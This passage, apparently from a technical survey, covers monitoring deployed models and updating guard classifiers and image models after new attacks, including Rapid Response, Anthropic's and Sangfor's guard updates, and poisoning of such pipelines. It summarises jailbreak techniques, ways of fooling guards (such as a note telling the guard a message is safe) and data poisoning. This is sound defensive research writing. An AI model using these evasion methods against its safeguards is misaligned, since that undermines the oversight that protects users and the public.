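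| Opt-in reporting | Whatever the owner agrees to send | People attacking their own devices won't agree |
| Decoy devices | Everything, but only from devices that the vendor runs itself | The attacker has to come across one |

*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) combines random sampling with on-device summaries to monitor image classifiers on phones. After each prediction, the phone checks whether the model gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9. It sends the result of this check to the vendor with the phone's identity and location, the time and the model version. It also uploads 1% of the images by default. Software in the data centre then looks for what the uncertain predictions have in common, such as a place or a model version.

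Uploading a random 1% of images is a poor way to catch attacks. Suppose 100,000 cameras each process 1,000 images a day, so the vendor receives a million images a day. If an attacker shows 20 altered images to one camera, the chance that the vendor receives any of them is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Someone then has to find it among the other million. The attacker would have to use 69 images for the chance to reach one half.

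Uploading only the cases the model is uncertain about would catch some attacks efficiently, but it would miss others, because an attacker can use their own copy of the device to find an altered image that the model misreads with high confidence. Hao and colleagues' system also uses low confidence as its warning sign, but they designed it for natural changes, such as weather and faulty cameras, rather than for attacks meant to avoid detection. It raised accuracy by an average of 15% on photographs taken from cars, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks it would detect. The system also relies on the same problem affecting many devices, and an attacker may only want to get past one camera.

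Sending summaries uses little bandwidth. *TinyMLOps* suggests storing statistics on the device until it connects to Wi-Fi, or asking the user's permission to share them. Summaries can still compromise privacy, since a record of where and when a phone took each picture reveals a lot about its owner even without the pictures.

The value of opt-in reporting depends on who the attacker is. The owner of a device is usually the victim of an altered image or a prompt injection, and may be glad to report it. In a jailbreak, the owner is often the attacker and can leave reporting off. Decoys also work better against some attackers than others. A vendor could have its own browser agents browse the web and record everything, and they would probably encounter some prompt injections, since thousands of pages contain them. But a decoy camera is unlikely to record someone trying to get into a particular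 building, because that person has no reason to walk past it.

### Deciding whether an attack is new

An incoming example may be a new type of attack, a variant of an old one or a false alarm. According to Gavish, Google staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already have it, record the technique and the kind of harm, and assign it to someone. They also generate variants of it as training data.

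Blocking a variant of a known attack may require only a new rule or a few more training examples. Google can block certain text with a simple configuration change, which is faster than retraining a model. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its guard classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness exposed by an attack could take weeks or months.

Anthropic later found a weakness of the slower kind. Testers got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its answers. The guard that read those answers wasn't given the question, so the answers looked harmless. More training examples would probably not have helped much, because real answers about food look the same. Anthropic replaced the separate input and output guards with one that reads both sides of the conversation. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more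 computing power. Anthropic later reduced that by using a check that needs little computing power to decide which conversations the full guard should read.

Sorting examples by hand is slow, and a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can do part of it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a small guard classifier with such a detector. It turns each prompt $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. From the training prompts, the researchers calculate the average list for safe prompts, $\mu_{\text{safe}}$, and for unsafe ones, $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$, as well as a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how much the numbers normally vary. The distance of a new prompt from class $c$ is

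$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

The $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary prompts hardly vary. The guard flags the prompt if it is too far from both averages. In the best-performing version, "too far" meant further than 99% of the training prompts.

Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,050 jailbreak prompts made with ten known methods, along with 954 ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The guard then had to learn from a median of two flagged prompts to reach its best performance against a given method.

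The detector's 96.8% precision would be much lower in normal use, because more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. The published figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the detector would flag about 95 jailbreaks and 3,500 ordinary prompts in every 100,000 prompts, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real.

The ordinary prompts in the test were also very similar to the training data, which consisted of prompts under 100 characters long, and none were of an unfamiliar kind. One of the ten jailbreak methods was to translate the request into Zulu, so the detector may flag an innocent question in Zulu. In the experiment, every prompt the guard learned from was a real jailbreak. If a vendor let it learn from everything it flagged, it could learn to block prompts in Zulu. An attacker could also submit misleading examples.

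Many successful injections don't look unusual, so this kind of detector could miss them. It also doesn't distinguish fifty different attacks from one attack reworded fifty times. Someone still has to read the flagged prompts, or at least a sample, before the vendor trains on them.

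## Updating a guard classifier from a few observed attacks

A guard classifier can miss most jailbreak attempts that use a method it wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues tried three such methods on an existing guard, LlamaGuard-8B. The guard caught 50% of prompts when the harmful request was wrapped in a template, 20% when it was hidden in program code, and 12% when it was written in Base64, a standard way to encode data as plain characters.

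A vendor that wants to retrain the guard may have only one or two examples of the new attack, and a guard trained on those alone may not recognise the same trick in other words. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write hundreds of similar attacks for the guard to train on, a step they called proliferation. They suggested that developers could aim to notice each new type of jailbreak quickly and block it before it does much harm, instead of looking for a defence that withstands every jailbreak.

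### The method

Rapid Response has five steps:

1. **Observe.** The developer finds a jailbreak that worked, by checking the model's answers afterwards.
2. **Proliferate.** A language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and then writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy to ask for something else. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests.
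3. **Add harmless queries.** Without these, the guard could get a perfect score by blocking everything. Peng and colleagues used as many harmless queries as attacks, all from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.
4. **Adapt the guard.** In the most successful version, the existing guard trains once on the whole set of 10,000 to 12,000 prompts.
5. **Reset the threshold.** The developer adjusts it so that the system refuses about as often as it did before.

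Suppose someone gets a model to explain bomb-making by presenting the request as a film scene. The proliferation model might then write scenes about identity theft or breaking into a computer network. Because the subject varies, the guard has to learn to recognise the film-scene trick.

Some of the generated prompts are useless or harmful as training data. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the proliferation model was supposed to write a jailbreak about making a bomb from household items, but it wrote a request for a device that would warn a community of an emergency. Training on this prompt as an attack teaches the guard to block a reasonable request.

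### The benchmark

Peng and colleagues tested the method on six published jailbreak strategies. For each, they also prepared a variant that the guard never trained on, to imitate an attacker who adjusts a strategy after it stops working.

| Strategy | Form the guard trained on | Altered variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until it works | Also misspells or translates some words |
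| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Also encodes the user's messages |
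| Cipher | Writes the request in a simple code | Uses Morse code |

The target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For all three, the same guard, Llama-Guard-2-8B, checked the user's prompt before the model answered. Peng and colleagues applied the strategies to three separate sets of 100 harmful requests, one for training and two for testing, and used another language model to judge whether each attack succeeded.

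They then compared five ways to use the new examples, four of which leave the guard's own weights unchanged.

| Method | What the update changes | Attacks of the same form | Altered variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | Adds text patterns to a blocklist | Large reduction from one example | Much less effective |
| Guard fine-tuning | The guard's weights and threshold | Largest reduction | Largest reduction |
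| Embedding classifier | A small classifier that reads a numerical summary of the prompt | Needs more examples | Much less effective |
| Few-shot guard | Stored attacks that the guard sees alongside the new prompt | Needs more examples | Loses less than regular expressions do |
| Defence prompt | Text that the system adds to the user's prompt | Needs more examples | Sometimes more effective |

A regular expression is a text pattern, such as "pretend" followed within a few words by "no rules". Peng and colleagues had a language model write one for each attack, giving it up to five tries to produce an expression that matched the attack but no known harmless queries.

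The embedding classifier turns a prompt into a list of numbers $f(x)$ and estimates the probability that it is an attack as

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot f(x)+b)}}.$$

An update changes only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, so training is quick. But the updated classifier can't separate two prompts if $f(x)$ is nearly the same for both, and it did much worse on the altered variants.

With one observed example of each attack strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on attacks of the same form and 93.6% on altered variants. All five methods made the system refuse more harmless queries, but fine-tuning increased these refusals the least. Peng and colleagues think the increase was smallest partly because the guard had trained on harmless queries from the same collection as the test queries.

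Fine-tuning also benefited most from proliferation. When the guard trained on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets. With all 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. Replacing the weakest proliferation model with the strongest cut attack success by roughly 40%, although some larger models did worse than smaller ones. A vendor with a modest budget should therefore probably generate more examples rather than pay for the best model.

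These results are now mainly of historical interest because the target models date from 2024 or earlier and today's attackers have better tools for getting past a guard.

### Resetting the threshold

Retraining changes the scores that a guard gives to every prompt, including harmless ones, so the old threshold may no longer suit it. Let $s(x)$ be the old guard's score for a prompt and $\tau$ the threshold above which it blocks. On a set $H$ of harmless prompts, its refusal rate is

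$$r(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of prompts in }H\text{ with }s(x)>\tau}{\text{number of prompts in }H}.$$

The vendor calculates the same rate for the new guard and chooses a threshold $\tau'$ that makes the two equal.

Suppose the old guard blocks 50 of 10,000 harmless prompts with a threshold of 0.5, and the retrained guard would block 120 at the same threshold. The vendor sorts the new scores and finds that only 50 exceed 0.71. Raising the threshold to 0.71 brings the number of blocked harmless prompts back to 50, but it also lets through any attack that scores between 0.5 and 0.71. The new weights and threshold have to reach a device together, because a device that installs only the weights will block more than twice as many harmless prompts as before.

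Without this step, it is hard to tell whether a guard has improved or just become stricter. Peng and colleagues reset the threshold using harmless queries from the training data. The guard probably gave these lower scores than it would give to new ones, which may be why refusals still rose slightly. A separate set of recent harmless prompts would be a safer basis for the threshold.

Keeping the average refusal rate constant can also hide a change in who gets refused. If the new guard blocks 40 more questions about chemistry and 40 fewer about cooking, the rate stays the same, but people who ask about chemistry, such as teachers, are refused more often.

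### What the benchmark leaves out

Most importantly, Peng and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who responds to the update. They fixed the altered variants in advance, so nobody revised a prompt after seeing it fail against the retrained guard. Some variants were also mild, such as adding more examples to a prompt that was already full of them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design attacks around it. Most guard classifiers failed when Nasr and colleagues later let attackers adapt to them.

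Attackers can also manipulate the guard itself. Llama-Guard-2 blocked every plain many-shot jailbreak, so Peng and colleagues added a note to each message telling the guard that the message was safe, and this got past it. After retraining, the guard blocked these particular prompts, but it was still a language model that could follow instructions in the text it was supposed to check.

Despite its name, the benchmark is also a poor measure of speed. It counts how many examples the guard needs, but not the hours or months it takes to get the first one. The harmless queries were also easy because WildChat's publishers had filtered out inappropriate content, so a guard could do well on them and still block a nurse asking about overdoses.

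Even a fast update may come too late if a single answer can cause serious harm, or if an attacker only needs a camera to open a door once. Rapid Response works better when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the developer may block the jailbreak before the attacker finishes.

### Use at Anthropic

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025 for the guard classifiers on Claude Opus 4, which at first covered only biological weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company sorts new jailbreaks by severity and aims to strengthen its classifiers against them within days to weeks.

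Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who were paid or invited to attack an earlier guard. It split the prompts by date, trained a guard on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than the one using six strategies from published papers, because the later prompts included attacks the testers had devised in the meantime. But the testers wrote all the prompts before the new guard existed, so this test doesn't show either how well that guard would withstand people trying to beat it.

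Creating the new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took 1–2 hours, but deploying it could take days. In that case, computing accounts for very little of the delay, and a faster training method would hardly help.

After the update, the guard wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected to reduce this by adding more harmless questions on advanced biology to the training data. That seems likely to work, but someone has to think of the right subjects before customers run into the problem.

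Anthropic also predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks covering most questions in a dangerous field would be available on at most 10–20% of days. If one such jailbreak appeared each month, the company would have three to six days to deal with it. A simple classifier change that took the full 10 days would be too slow, and a redesign could come months too late.

Deciding which jailbreaks need the fastest response is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic considers how widely known a jailbreak is, how many questions it works on, how much it degrades the answers, and how much a fix would burden the company and its legitimate users. There is no agreed scale for these factors, but Anthropic has since proposed a framework for rating severity so that developers and governments can at least describe a jailbreak in the same terms.

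### Sangfor's automated updates

The Chinese security company Sangfor gives a more detailed account of a guard in regular use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated a small guard for commercial language models since April 2026. The guard has 1.7 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as the one Peng and colleagues used.

Sangfor's security staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then generate 4,000 training examples in about five hours, and checking and selecting them takes another three. Training takes about six hours. The whole update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needs a corrective round of training, compared with 40–90 hours when staff did the work by hand. These figures exclude the time before Sangfor notices the threat and the final review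 before release.

The harmless examples suit the task better than random conversations because they share a style or subject with the attacks. If attackers start to disguise requests in classical Chinese, the system also rewrites innocent requests in classical Chinese, so that the guard doesn't learn to block the style. For a new harmful subject, it generates harmless questions about that subject. For example, a guard learning to block help with illegal gambling also trains on requests for advice about quitting gambling.

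This matters because a guard can miss harmful prompts or block harmless ones when it is given new kinds of prompts. Before its updates, Sangfor's guard caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling. It caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. Retraining it only on attacks could easily have made it block more harmless prompts.

Ming and colleagues therefore choose training examples based on the current guard's mistakes. They run the guard eight times on each example and keep any example that it gets wrong at least once or answers with low confidence. They also add some of the easier examples, with a higher proportion from the label that the guard already handles well. The updated guard caught 99% of harmful gambling requests and 98% of harmful role-play prompts, and blocked less than 2% of the harmless ones in each case.

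Choosing examples this way may help more by reducing computation than by improving accuracy. For role-play, a guard trained on all 4,000 examples did just as well as one trained on the 2,235 selected. Each version trains on the examples kept from all earlier rounds, so a smaller set also reduces the computation needed for every later update.

The system decides whether to release an updated version from its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked prompts that were attacks. It releases a version that scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the version scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. Versions in between get the corrective training.

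The 5-point allowance is measured against the previous version, so small losses could add up over several updates. This didn't happen in the paper's six rounds. The score for classical Chinese was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth, and the guard's scores on five of six general safety tests ended slightly higher than they began.

From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generated the examples were weak in that language. A vendor that sells devices worldwide would probably run into this problem more often.

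These are good results for such a small guard, but Sangfor's own staff and their collaborators produced them. "Dealt with" means only that the guard reached the required score on collected examples, so attackers might still get around the update soon afterwards.

### Letting the guard label its own training data

A vendor could also retrain the guard on a fixed schedule, without waiting for reports of new attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* tested this on jailbreaks and ordinary prompts dated between February and December 2023. A guard trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later.

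The researchers then had the guard label each week's prompts and retrained it on those labels. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks the guard missed from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on human labels did no better.

The guard could keep up because most new jailbreaks resembled old ones. If it already recognises a popular role-play prompt, it will probably label a slightly different version correctly and learn from it, which prepares it for the next version. But if a completely new method appears, the guard labels it harmless and then trains on that mistake. The experiment also assumed that attackers didn't know about the guard or try to avoid it.

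To catch entirely new jailbreak methods, the researchers added a separate check on what a suspicious prompt does. The check removes the harmful request, inserts ten others about different kinds of harm, and sends the results to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the prompt is probably a reusable jailbreak. The check missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. It was less accurate overall than the self-trained guard but found some attacks that the guard had missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, not to retrain the guard automatically.

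A detector for unusual prompts has a different weakness because it can miss harmful text that looks ordinary. Ming and colleagues tested Yang and colleagues' method on one example, misinformation about territorial claims. The detector never flagged it, so the guard never adapted and had an F1 score of 19. Sangfor's guard scored 99 after people had identified the problem.

### Keeping poisoned examples out

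Attackers can poison a pipeline that trains on submitted attacks by planting training examples that make the next guard misbehave, such as by blocking harmless requests or letting certain attacks through. Huang, Chang and colleagues (*Rapid Poison*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) corrupted a Rapid Response pipeline by poisoning 1% of its training data, which took 18 submissions.

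The first precaution is to record, for every training example, who submitted the original attack, when they submitted it, and which model generated the variant. A vendor can then look more closely at a new account that sends 18 jailbreaks in an afternoon. If a source later turns out to be malicious, the vendor can delete everything that came from it and retrain. Sangfor trains each version from the same base model, so deleted examples have no effect on the next version. If each version were trained from the previous one, the damage could persist.

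Limiting how much data each source can contribute makes poisoning harder, but the limit should apply to generated variants as well as submissions. In Peng and colleagues' setup, one observed example could lead to 1,000 variants in a training set of 12,000, so a single submission could determine about 8% of the data. Suppose instead that the training set has 6,000 examples, each submission produces about three of them, and no source may supply more than 0.1%. Each source can then contribute two submissions, and an attacker would need nine accounts to plant 18.

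Opening nine accounts is not hard, so limits work best when submitters have to prove who they are. The limits also conflict with the purpose of Rapid Response, which is to learn from the first person who reports something new. A vendor could allow exceptions after staff have read the submission and checked the variants.

Automatic screening can remove many poisoned submissions before proliferation. When Huang and colleagues tested a language model as the screener, it missed about 10% of poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 through, and limiting the number accepted from each source would make this much harder. But the model missed 24% of the hardest type, and attackers who could test their submissions against it would presumably get more through.

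A proliferation model that is harder to manipulate may help more. In one test, the poisoned guard wrongly blocked 98% of harmless questions about law. After Huang and colleagues switched to a more resistant proliferation model, the rate fell to zero. They warn that they used fixed attacks and that other researchers have already defeated the same model with stronger attacks.

Some poisoned examples will still get through, so the vendor also has to test the finished guard. An average refusal rate is not enough. If legal questions make up 0.5% of harmless traffic, blocking nearly all of them raises the overall rate by only about half a percentage point. If the vendor then resets the threshold, even that increase could disappear, because the guard would become more lenient on everything else.

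The vendor should therefore measure false positives separately for each subject, and for formats such as multiple-choice questions and program code. A hundred harmless prompts per category would be enough to reveal a serious problem. If the guard blocks none of them, it probably blocks fewer than 3% of similar prompts. These tests won't reveal damage in categories that were left out. They also can't show whether the guard has started to let attacks through, so the vendor has to rerun old attacks too, including ones that the new training data didn't cover.

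People should read the original submissions and a random sample of the variants. If 1% of the variants are bad, a reviewer who reads 100 has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and a reviewer who reads 300 has a 95% chance. The reviewer may still fail to recognise a bad example, especially among hundreds of prompts that are all supposed to look malicious. Ming and colleagues nevertheless require human confirmation before every update, partly to make their system harder to poison. This confirmation takes about two of the 16 hours.

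## Retraining the protected model without losing protection against old attacks

A guard classifier can block a jailbreak before it reaches the protected model. Such a classifier is often less useful against an altered photograph, because the error is in how the protected model processes images, and the usual remedy is to retrain that model. Training on a new attack can undo the protection against older ones, a problem researchers call forgetting. A vendor could avoid this by retraining on every known attack each time, but retraining takes longer as the number of attacks grows.

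### Adversarial training

Adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may do to an image. Let $C(x)$ be all the altered versions of image $x$ that the limit allows. Training then looks for the model $h$ with the lowest average loss when the attacker picks the worst version of every image:

$$\min_h\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\ \ell(h(x'),y_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training images, $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's answer is.

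No computer can try every allowed version, so the training program searches for one that the model handles badly. Dai and colleagues used a ten-step search in their experiments. At each step, the program changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then pulls the image back if it has gone past the limit. After the last step, the program adjusts the model's weights so that the model does better on the altered image. It has to repeat the search on every pass through the training images because the adjusted model has different weak points.

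Each search step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step, so adversarial training with ten search steps takes roughly eleven times as much as ordinary training. Running four different attacks on every image multiplies the computation again.

### Short updates with a penalty

Dai and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less computation, which they call continual robust training. The vendor trains a model fully against the attacks it knows about and releases it. When a new attack appears, the vendor fine-tunes the existing model, training it a little further instead of starting again. In the main experiments, the initial training took 100 passes through the images and each update took 10.

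The vendor also has to decide which attacks to train on during an update. Dai and colleagues compared three choices:

- Train on the new attack only.
- Run every known attack on each image and train on whichever does the most damage. This is the MAX method, which also works for training from scratch.
- Use one attack for each small batch of images, picking an attack more often if the model is doing badly against it. Croce and Hein devised this method in 2022 for a narrower set of attacks.

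The last two involve replay, which means training on old attacks again so that the model doesn't forget them. To any of the three, the vendor can add a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\mathcal{L}+\lambda R,\qquad R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\ \lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the usual adversarial training loss. $h(x)$ lists the model's raw scores for the possible answers, and $R$ measures how far an attacker can move those scores from their values on the clean image, averaged over the training images. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of $R$.

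Suppose a camera's model scores a clean picture 3.0 for "person" and 1.0 for "dog", and scores the worst altered version 2.2 and 1.6. The answer is still "person", but the scores have moved by $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.6^2}=1.0$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty for this image is 0.5. Training therefore reduces changes in the scores even on images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

### Why the penalty might help with other attacks

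Dai and colleagues prove a result about one model facing two attacks, which can make the changes in $C_1$ and $C_2$. Let $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ be the model's expected losses under these attacks, with $\mathcal{L}_1$ the larger. For a random sample of $n$ images, the following holds with probability at least $1-\rho$:

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\ \le\ \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

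$M_1$ limits how quickly the loss can change as the scores change, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss.

In the proof, the losses on any one image differ by at most $M_1$ times the distance between the scores produced under the two attacks. That distance is at most the first set's distance from the clean scores plus the second set's. Averaging over the images gives the sum in the formula, and the last term allows for an unrepresentative sample.

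If neither attack can change the model's scores much, the model can't be much weaker against one than against the other. It could still fail equally badly against both, but Dai and colleagues prove a similar bound on the gap in performance between clean images and the worse of the two attacks. A model that does well on clean images must therefore do nearly as well under attack if its scores hardly change.

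The theorem compares two attacks on the same model rather than one attack before and after an update, so it doesn't directly limit forgetting. The vendor also can't penalise movement under attacks it doesn't know about, and these may still move the scores a long way. The case for the penalty therefore depends mostly on experiments.

### Four attacks in sequence

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The model learned about four attacks in this order:

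1. An attack that limits the overall size of the change to the image.
2. A spatial attack, which warps the image by moving pixels slightly.
3. An attack that may change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.
4. A recolouring attack, which shifts the image's colours.

Fine-tuning on the spatial attack alone reduced robust accuracy on the first attack (the share of images still classified correctly under it) from 69.7% to 45.45%. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 69.84% to 62.22%.

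The result is not due to the update alone, because this model had also trained with the penalty from the beginning. Before training on any warped images, it already classified 48.23% of images correctly under the spatial attack, compared with 2.08% for the ordinary model, so it had less to learn from the update.

The penalty also didn't prevent forgetting when the vendor kept training on only the newest attack. By the end of the sequence, replay mattered more.

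| Method | Union accuracy on all four attacks | Average accuracy over the four | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.49% | 42.26% | 3.11 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 19.20% | 46.01% | 4.24 |
| One attack per batch | 29.44% | 54.41% | 2.34 |
| One attack per batch, with penalty | 34.92% | 58.85% | 3.35 |
| Fine-tuning with MAX | 36.02% | 57.71% | 8.45 |
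| Retraining from scratch with MAX | 37.44% | 54.18% | 61.09 |

With the penalty and one attack per batch, the whole sequence took 26.86 hours, including the initial training. Retraining once from scratch with MAX took 61.09 hours but gave a higher union accuracy. A vendor that retrained from scratch after each new attack would need several runs, each taking most of that time. The paper's appendix gives shorter times for some of these runs, including 55.54 hours for MAX.

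Fine-tuning with MAX and no penalty also worked well. The initial training and three updates took 26.75 hours in total, almost exactly as long as with the penalty, and the final union accuracy was slightly higher. The advantage of the penalty is that more of the training happens before the new attacks appear, so the three updates took 9.69 hours, compared with 18.07 hours with MAX. The initial model was also much safer before the updates, with a union accuracy on all four attacks of 31.27%, compared with 1.24% without the penalty.

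Full retraining can also take less than a day. Dai and colleagues also trained a model from scratch in 13.15 hours, using one randomly chosen attack per batch, and it reached a union accuracy of 30.76%.

For a model this small, a faster method shortens the exposure window by two or three days at most. That matters to a vendor that can test and release an update within a week, but it would have made almost no difference to a fix like Apple's, which took 160 days.

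The best of these models classified only 37.44% of images correctly when the attacker could use whichever of the four attacks worked. Continual robust training reduces the computation needed for updates, but the defence it maintains is weak. A camera that controls a door would also need another safeguard, such as a PIN.

### Other images and other orders

The penalty was less reliable on other image datasets. Dai and colleagues ran the same sequence on ImageNette, which has larger photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has tiny photographs in 100 classes.

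| Images | One attack per batch | The same, with penalty | Retraining from scratch with MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.44% | 34.92% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette | 36.31% | 42.62% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.57% | 8.11% | 18.74% |

These are union accuracies after the fourth attack. The penalty helped on ImageNette, although full retraining was far better, but the penalty made the result worse on CIFAR-100. Dai and colleagues suggest that resisting several attacks at once is very hard with so many classes. Most products must recognise more than ten kinds of object, so the CIFAR-10 result is probably optimistic for them.

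The order of the attacks matters too. When training on CIFAR-10 began with the attack that changes every pixel, the final union accuracy was 38.24% instead of 34.92%. A vendor can choose which attack to train on first only if it already knows several, and nobody has a good rule for that choice yet.

Training longer also helps. With 25 passes per update instead of 10, the original CIFAR-10 sequence ended at 36.83%, close to the result of full retraining. The last update took 7.78 hours.

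Using random noise in the penalty instead of searching for the worst change saves time, but it is a poor choice during updates because it often lowered union accuracy. It worked during initial training, where it raised the union accuracy of a model trained only on the first attack from 0.10% to 6.23% over twelve different attacks, about as much as the full penalty did.

### Learning from a few captured images

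Dai and colleagues can easily replay old attacks because they have a program that generates each one. They can rerun it on the original training images, so they don't need to save the altered ones. A vendor can usually do the same with an attack that researchers have published. If the attack came from a criminal, the vendor may have only a few altered images and not know how to make more.

Continual Adversarial Defense, the maintained system from Wang and colleagues, is meant for this case. In the version revised in August 2025, each update uses ten examples per class. The system leaves the protected model unchanged and adds a second classifier, the defence model, which learns to classify attacked images. Building and updating the system involves four techniques.

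Each update gives the defence model new classes for images altered by the new attack. With $N$ original classes, an image with label $y$ gets the label $y+N\times i$ during update $i$. If "cat" is class 3 of 10, a cat altered by the second new attack becomes class 23. To get the final answer, the system divides the predicted class number by 10 and keeps the remainder, which is 3. Each update trains only the part of the model that recognises the new classes, and the part that extracts features from the image stays fixed.

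A model that trains on ten examples can easily memorise them without learning the general pattern. The builders therefore reserve space for later attacks during the initial training by adding empty placeholder classes, which push the features of the real classes into tighter groups. They have to decide in advance how many attacks to leave room for.

For each class under each attack, the system stores one prototype, the average of the example images' features. Later updates train on these prototypes along with the new images, which is a form of replay that takes up little memory. For CIFAR-10, the system stores ten prototypes per attack instead of 100 images.

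A small network combines the answers of the protected model and the defence model, weighting each according to the image. The protected model mostly handles clean images, and the defence model mostly handles attacked ones.

Wang and colleagues removed some of these parts one at a time and tested the system on a sequence of four very different attacks on CIFAR-10. The full system averaged 85.3% accuracy over the attacks. This fell to 71.8% without the reserved space and to 78.5% without the prototypes. Removing the combining network didn't affect accuracy on attacked images but cut accuracy on clean ones from 95.8% to 55.9%.

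On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, the system faced nine closely related attacks one after another. It classified between 82% and 84% of images correctly under each attack, and its accuracy on clean images was 88.1%, compared with 89.8% for the unprotected model. But the system uses ten examples per class, or 1,000 images, for each new attack. A vendor that collects these images from successful attacks would have many victims before it had enough.

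The results were worse when the attacks differed more. In a longer CIFAR-10 sequence, average accuracy over the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% at the start to 78.2% after eight updates. A version with no limits on examples or memory, which trained a separate defence model for each attack, stayed at about 95%.

Wang and colleagues report much higher accuracy than Dai and colleagues, but against much weaker attackers. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the defence, so their attacks target the protected model without it, while Dai and colleagues computed theirs against the defended model. The accuracy Wang and colleagues report therefore gives little indication of how well the system would resist attacks on a device the attacker owns.

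### Whether updates eventually become unnecessary

Wang and colleagues also claim that the benefit of further updates levels off. There are too few real attacks to test this, so they generated artificial ones. After each update, they measured accuracy on four real attacks that the system had never trained on. The average rose from 71.9% before the updates to about 86% after 20 and 88.7% after 30, and stayed there up to 40. They suggest that a defence trained on a wide enough variety of attacks might eventually need no more updates.

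The evidence for this is weak. All four test attacks make small changes across the whole image, as the initial training attack does, so the experiment mainly shows that the system can learn one family of attacks thoroughly. It provides little evidence about other families, such as warping. In the sequence with more varied attacks, accuracy was still falling at the end. Real attackers also have a reason to look for whatever the training left out, and an artificial sequence doesn't reproduce that search. I would not plan a product's support period around this result.

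AIR, Zhou and Hua's 2024 system, also updates a model without storing old attacks. It trains the new version to imitate the old version's outputs on noisy and blended copies of the new images. Wang and colleagues criticise its low accuracy on both clean and attacked images, but Zhou and Hua tested it under harder conditions, with an attacker who could see the defended model. AIR is now mainly of interest as an early attempt.

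### Negative flips

An update can improve all of a model's average scores and still cause it to get some inputs wrong that the old version handled correctly. These inputs are called negative flips. Researchers first used the term for ordinary mistakes, and Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) extended it to attacks in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They count an image as losing protection if the attack failed against the old version but succeeds against the new one. They compute the attack separately for each version, because altered pixels that target the old weights may have no effect on the new ones.

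Here is an invented example with five pictures from a security camera, each under attack:

| Picture | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Courier with a parcel | Correct | Correct |
| Child on a bicycle | Wrong | Correct |
| Neighbour's dog | Wrong | Correct |
| Man climbing the fence | Correct | Wrong |
| Parked van | Wrong | Wrong |

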